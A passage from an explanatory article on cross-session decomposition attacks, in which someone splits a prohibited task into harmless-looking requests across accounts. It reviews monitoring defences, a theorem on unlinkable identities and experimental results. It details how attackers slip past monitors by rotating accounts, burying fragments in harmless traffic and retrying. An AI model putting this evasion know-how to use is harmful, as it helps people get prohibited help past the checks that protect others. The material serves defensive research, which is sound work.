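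These figures assume that the second check can clear most of the sessions the first flagged by mistake. If the same model reads the same text again, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. A more capable model might do better, and so might a check with new evidence, such as the files an agent has written or the user's explanation of what the pieces are for. At the fourth tile, for example, the picture service could join the four tiles and compare the result with the posters its customers have marked confidential.

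The service must also decide what to do with the fourth tile in the meantime. An automated check may take seconds, so the service can hold the tile until it finishes. A human reviewer might take hours. Holding every flagged conversation that long would interrupt thousands of harmless users, but releasing the tiles would let the assistant finish his copy. The service could instead keep answering his unrelated requests and hold back only further pieces of the poster. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that future monitors should guide the user towards a safe and helpful reply, rather than only pass or block.

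A second check also makes early flags less disruptive. Taking a closer look at the second tile delays the designer by a few seconds, whereas ending the conversation there would drive her away. The service still has four more tiles in which to decide.

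## Linking fragments across sessions and accounts

The picture service could recognise a grid at the fourth tile because the first three were in the same record. If the printer's assistant opens a new account for each tile, every record contains only one, and a monitor that checks one conversation at a time can't combine them. The service must first find his twelve requests among everyone else's. If 1,000 accounts each send one request, there are about 2 × 10²⁷ possible sets of twelve. The service can't inspect them all, so it needs a quick way to guess which requests belong together.

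A wrong guess about which requests belong together can split the assistant's tiles between several groups, so that no group contains the whole poster. It can also put strangers' requests into one group, so that several honest customers look like one attacker.

### One customer's history

The simplest way to link fragments is by account. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested monitors that follow one user through many conversations, assuming that the user keeps the same account. The simplest monitor checked only the user's latest requests, fewer than 100 at a time. It worked well when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but when the attacker sent many harmless requests between fragments, the earlier fragments were no longer among the requests it checked.

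A better version scored every request and kept the 30 most suspicious, regardless of age, for a language model to read together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a harmful case above a harmless one rose from 71% when it read single requests to 86% when it read these collections. With a smaller model that the researchers had trained on such attacks, the chance rose only from 76% to 79%. Large numbers of harmless requests still increased false alarms considerably.

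This design works only if the fragments look at least slightly suspicious, because thirty stranger requests would soon displace an ordinary one, such as a request for lemon curd.

### Clusters of requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't rely on a user keeping the same account. It first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. An *embedding model* then turns the text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor adds the request to the existing cluster whose average list is closest, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.

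The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When a cluster has several moderately suspicious requests, or when a new request scores high but not high enough for immediate refusal, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The monitor compares each new request with the average of each cluster, so if a million past requests form 2,000 clusters, it makes only 2,000 comparisons. The language model read so few cases that about 99% of requests had negligible delay.

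To test the monitor, the researchers divided computer-security exercises among AI agents in separate accounts and hid this activity in ordinary agent and web traffic. They compared the monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but processed one agent's context at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
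| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped in both conditions and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, and an attacker who loses one fragment may still be able to collect the rest. The monitor also raises false alarms. In one run with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Harmless traffic on a real service would outnumber attacks by far more than 100 to 1, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of clustering narrows as the amount of harmless traffic grows.

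Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user names. They found that fragments of one campaign could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the researchers made the monitor consult several related clusters at once. The monitor also caught people who weren't dividing a task but trying variations of one persuasive prompt under different names, because the variations collected in the same cluster. Clustering therefore works best against campaigns that repeat similar requests, and less well against divided tasks, whose fragments can have much less in common.

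### Teaching a model which fragments share an aim

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an embedding model to place dissimilar fragments of the same harmful aim close together. Their collection of 3.62 million requests included fragments of 8,681 harmful aims that language models had split up. Training moved the fragments of each aim closer to one another and to the original, undivided request. It used harmless requests only to move the harmful ones away from them.

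TwinGate uses no information about accounts. When a request arrives, a standard embedding model looks for an earlier one with nearly the same meaning. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the decision it made on that request. Otherwise, the specially trained model looks for an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful aim, and one match is enough to block the new request.

TwinGate blocked at least one fragment in 77% of attacks whose harmful aims were left out of its training data, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker typically received one or two answers before it. Requiring two matching earlier requests instead of one reduced the share of attacks caught to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

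The low false-positive rate is less reassuring because the researchers took the harmless requests in this test from general collections of instructions and didn't choose them to match the fragments. Training that moves the rival's request for lemon curd towards the prohibited cake must also move an evening-class student's request if the wording is the same. If TwinGate then blocks one student, it will also block the next student who asks.

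### Searching past requests for a shared purpose

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* compares answering models on 600 harmful aims and also proposes a defence. The service keeps a bank of past requests. For each new request, a small model retrieves the earlier ones most likely to serve the same purpose, and a language model reads them with the new request and infers what task they would support together. The service doesn't block anyone just because two requests are similar.

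The researchers trained the retrieval model on pairs of requests from the same task. On reworded requests from new tasks, its top ten results contained 64.9% of the related fragments, compared with 58.8% for the best general-purpose model tested, which was more than 25 times larger. An 8-billion-parameter judge model detected 52.1% of harmful cases when given one retrieved request and 74.1% when given five. With five requests, 91.3% of its flags were correct, but that share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful tasks are rare.

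In another test, the researchers hid fragments among 50,000 real requests to a chatbot. The top search result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This dropped to 77.2% when they added, for each fragment, five similar requests with different purposes. The drop was largest for harmful fragments. In the hardest version of the test, none of the five retrieval models found a correct match for more than 62.2% of them. A few similar requests reduced accuracy more than tens of thousands of unrelated ones, and any busy service will receive requests that resemble common fragments.

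### The same requests from one person or three

Suppose that on Monday the rival uses three new accounts to ask the bakery's chat assistant for the sponge, the curd and the icing. On Tuesday, three students who never meet send the same requests at the same times of day, each from their own new account. The bakery's records for the two days differ only in the date and the account names.

A monitor that works only from these records has to treat both days alike, so it either lets the rival have the cake or refuses a student. Sun and colleagues prove this in their study of unlinkable identities, which appeared four months after TwinGate. Examining the assistant's replies wouldn't help, because they would also be the same on both days. Monday's requests are harmful because one person will combine the answers at home.

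The study uses *linkable group* to mean a set of requests that a service can recognize as coming from the same source. The rival's three harmless requests each fall in a different linkable group. Separate records for each group never show the whole cake, but a single record of everybody's requests shows it on both days.

### What it costs to stop a single attempt

The bakery can still stop the rival if it also refuses some honest people. Suppose 40 students ask for the sponge recipe, 10 for the curd and 50 for the icing, and the rival asks once for each. Refusing the curd recipe to everyone stops him while turning away the fewest students, 10 of the 100. If the bakery tosses a coin and refuses the curd recipe only on heads, it stops him half the time and turns away five students on average.

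The same reasoning applies to any number of prohibited tasks. For each task *h*, let *d*ₕ be the number of honest requests for its least popular fragment, and let *D* be the sum of these numbers over all the tasks. The attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the matching requests, so a policy that blocks it with probability *r* must also block, on average, a share *r* of the honest requests for the same fragment. Stopping task *h* with probability *r* therefore means refusing, on average, at least *r* × *d*ₕ honest requests.

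Let *s* be the attacker's chance of success on whichever task suits him best. The policy must then stop every task with a probability of at least 1 − *s*. If *B* is the average number of honest refusals, adding up the costs gives *B* ≥ (1 − *s*)*D*, or

*s* ≥ 1 − *B*/*D*.

A policy can reach this limit by making one random choice for all the tasks. With probability *B*/*D* it blocks the least popular fragment of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

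The 91 tasks in the study need 365 separate pieces of functionality, which the researchers call operations. With one matched benign request for each operation, every *d*ₕ is 1 and *D* is 91, so stopping every attack means refusing 91 of the 365 benign requests, or 24.9%. If the operator may refuse only 1% of them, *B* is 3.65 and the attacker's success rate is at least 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%. With all 11,393 matched requests the researchers produced, *D* is 1,998. Stopping every attack then means refusing 17.5% of the matched requests, and with a 1% cap the attacker's success rate is at least about 94%.

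These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker fixes his plan in advance and asks for each fragment once.
- He needs every operation and can't get any of them elsewhere.
- No operation belongs to more than one task. If one did, a single refusal could disrupt several tasks, which would help the defender.
- Nothing that the service can see makes the attacker's request more likely than a matching one to be his.

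The theorem's other assumptions favor the monitor, which has a complete history, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request is useful for. A real monitor facing the same conditions would therefore do no better.

An operator might still accept these refusals to prevent a sufficiently grave harm. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests, and 1% of them, or 10,000, match a fragment of some prohibited task. Refusing 24.9% of those would mean about 2,490 refusals, or a quarter of a percent of all harmless requests. But the refusals would all fall on people who need certain operations, such as making lemon curd in the bakery example, and those people would be refused every time.

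### Why regular customers make defence easier

The bakery can do better if it can recognise honest users. Suppose the same students ask for curd every week from accounts that the bakery knows. A request for curd from a new account then stands out, so the bakery can refuse the first such request from any unfamiliar account and serve the regulars as usual. Each honest account risks one refusal at the start, which becomes a small fraction of its requests as it makes more of them.

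Sun and colleagues replayed their 11,393 matched requests under different groupings. When all the honest requests for each operation came from one stable group, a rule of this kind stopped all single-attempt attacks and refused about 0.8% of the matched requests, or roughly one per task. When every honest request came from a new group, the same protection required refusing 17.5%. For random groupings between these extremes, with refusals capped at 1%, the median success rate was 80%, and most results fell between 36% and 91%.

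A service whose customers keep their accounts for years is easier to defend than one that most people use briefly or anonymously. This advantage shrinks if an attacker can try again after a refusal, because he gets more chances and learns more about what the monitor allows from each decision. The service learns much less, because it can't tell whether it refused the attacker or a student.

### Ten policies tested on synthetic tasks

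The researchers started with 500 synthetic programming tasks from computer security and ran them only in a sealed test environment. They kept a task if commercial models refused it outright, a local model without safeguards failed to complete it alone, and the separately requested parts worked together. Of the 491 tasks put through the final procedure, 262 met these conditions. The main collection contains the 91 in which every operation had at least ten matched requests. Language models also wrote the matched requests, and the code produced for each request had to pass the same tests as the attacker's fragment.

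The researchers compared ten policies, including one that did nothing. A policy could refuse at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. They set each policy's threshold on one group of tasks and measured its performance on others. In these results, the attacker makes one attempt.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Matched requests refused | Unrelated requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
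| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model that reads the current request | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Language model with earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
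| Ledger of capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with the 365 known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of every request's operation, one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

No policy both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limits. Of the policies that stayed within the limits, only the running summary blocked any attacks, and it blocked fewer than 3%. The last policy in the table was given exact information about what each request was useful for, which no real service would have, and it still refused more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, it refused no honest requests, but attackers who used a new account for each fragment always succeeded.

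The researchers also tested the policies on 11 more families of tasks, which they had set aside while designing the defences. Every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of these attacks. Allowing repeated attempts removed nearly all the remaining protection.

The monitors failed because they couldn't tell an attacker's request for an operation from an honest one, not because they misunderstood the requests. Five of the eight practical scoring methods ranked requests for the 365 operations above unrelated ones in about 97% to 99% of comparisons. Some methods had seemed at first to separate attackers' requests from honest ones, but the researchers found that every matched honest request began with the same 162 characters, which the attackers' requests lacked. After the researchers deleted this opening, the scores were close to chance.

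The experiment builds in the theorem's main assumption, that attackers' requests look like honest users' requests. For each operation, the researchers rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so the wording could not identify the attacker. The results therefore show what happens when the assumption holds, but not how often it does. All the tasks are synthetic and come from one field, and the researchers selected the main group because it had many matched requests. Real users' requests for these operations might be rarer or easier to distinguish from an attacker's.

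The researchers also adapted the other groups' methods to read only requests. The clustering monitor was designed to read an agent's working context, which can contain more clues, so its score in the table isn't a fair measure of the original design. TwinGate's poor result is harder to dismiss, because Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao helped write both papers and had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The TwinGate settings that blocked anything and stayed within the limit for matched requests refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

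Attackers' accounts may also be less separate than the theorem assumes. OpenAI still noticed the programmer who used a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to his malware. The theorem's limit applies only to activity that an attacker keeps unlinked.

### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs information or control that the requests alone don't provide. Verified identity is the most direct example. If each person can hold only one account, all of that person's requests appear in a single history, which a monitor can check as it grows. Banks in the United States and the European Union already have to verify their customers' identities, and Brown and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use those checks to establish who is behind an account. However, identity checks wouldn't link accomplices who pool their answers or stop a thief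 from using a customer's access key.

Charging for new accounts also helps, but mainly against attackers who need many of them. At £5 per account, the reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities would have paid more than £100,000, while the rival baker would pay £15 for three. A waiting period before new accounts can make sensitive requests would hinder the baker more, but it would also delay every honest new user. Brown and colleagues add that opening and rotating accounts may itself create unusual patterns that the service could detect.

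With authorization, the service checks whether a person should have a fragment, so it doesn't need to predict who will combine it with others. The bakery might give the curd recipe only to enrolled students, just as DNA suppliers check that a laboratory has a legitimate purpose. This works well for operations with few honest users, most of whom belong to an institution that can vouch for them. It doesn't stop a rival who enrols, and it works poorly for lemon curd because many people have honest reasons to make it.

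A service can also control where its outputs run, for example by letting customers run generated programs only on its own computers, with restricted access to other systems. Customers would then have to assemble the components where the operator can check the whole program. However, many programmers need to run their code elsewhere, and this kind of control doesn't work for a recipe, which anyone can copy down.

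Sharing information between providers could help detect an attacker who gets different fragments from different companies. If the companies pooled their customers' requests, a monitor could find more links, but it would also have more unrelated customers whose requests it could wrongly connect. They could instead share only the identities of banned customers, as DNA suppliers could, but one of them would have to detect the attacker first. Neither arrangement covers an unrestricted model running on the attacker's own computer. The experiments by Sun and colleagues involve a single service, so they don't show how much sharing between providers would improve detection.

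### Objections on privacy and access

Linking fragments means storing and comparing the requests of people nobody suspects. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and a searchable record of these questions would be valuable to a thief, an employer or a government. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* acknowledges that its defence raises problems of consent, retention, access and auditing, and doesn't claim to solve them.

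A service can partly answer this objection by storing less. The 2026 clustering monitor stores only the more suspicious requests in its clusters, and TwinGate stores lists of numbers instead of text. But those numbers must preserve much of a request's meaning for the comparison to work. Storing only suspicious requests also leaves out the fragments that look most ordinary, so a service that wants to find those has to keep more of everyone's requests.

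People may also object to being judged by what strangers ask. The student could be refused her curd recipe because a stranger asked about almond sponge, and the bakery couldn't explain why without revealing the stranger's request. This is a strong reason for a link to prompt a closer look rather than an automatic refusal. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* likewise presents its method as a tool for monitoring and deciding which cases deserve attention.

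Identity checks exclude people who lack official documents or a bank account. They may also deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as somebody planning to leave a violent partner. A service can limit this harm by requiring checks only for a short list of sensitive operations. The checks then burden honest people who need those operations, especially those working alone, such as independent programmers, who have no employer to vouch for them.

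Sun and colleagues list privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy. In one version, an independent body checks a person's documents once and issues a digital credential. The person uses it to prove to the service that she has only one account there, without giving her name. The service can then link her requests under a pseudonym, which is all a cumulative check requires. She still has to trust the issuer, and a long enough history of questions may reveal who she is anyway.
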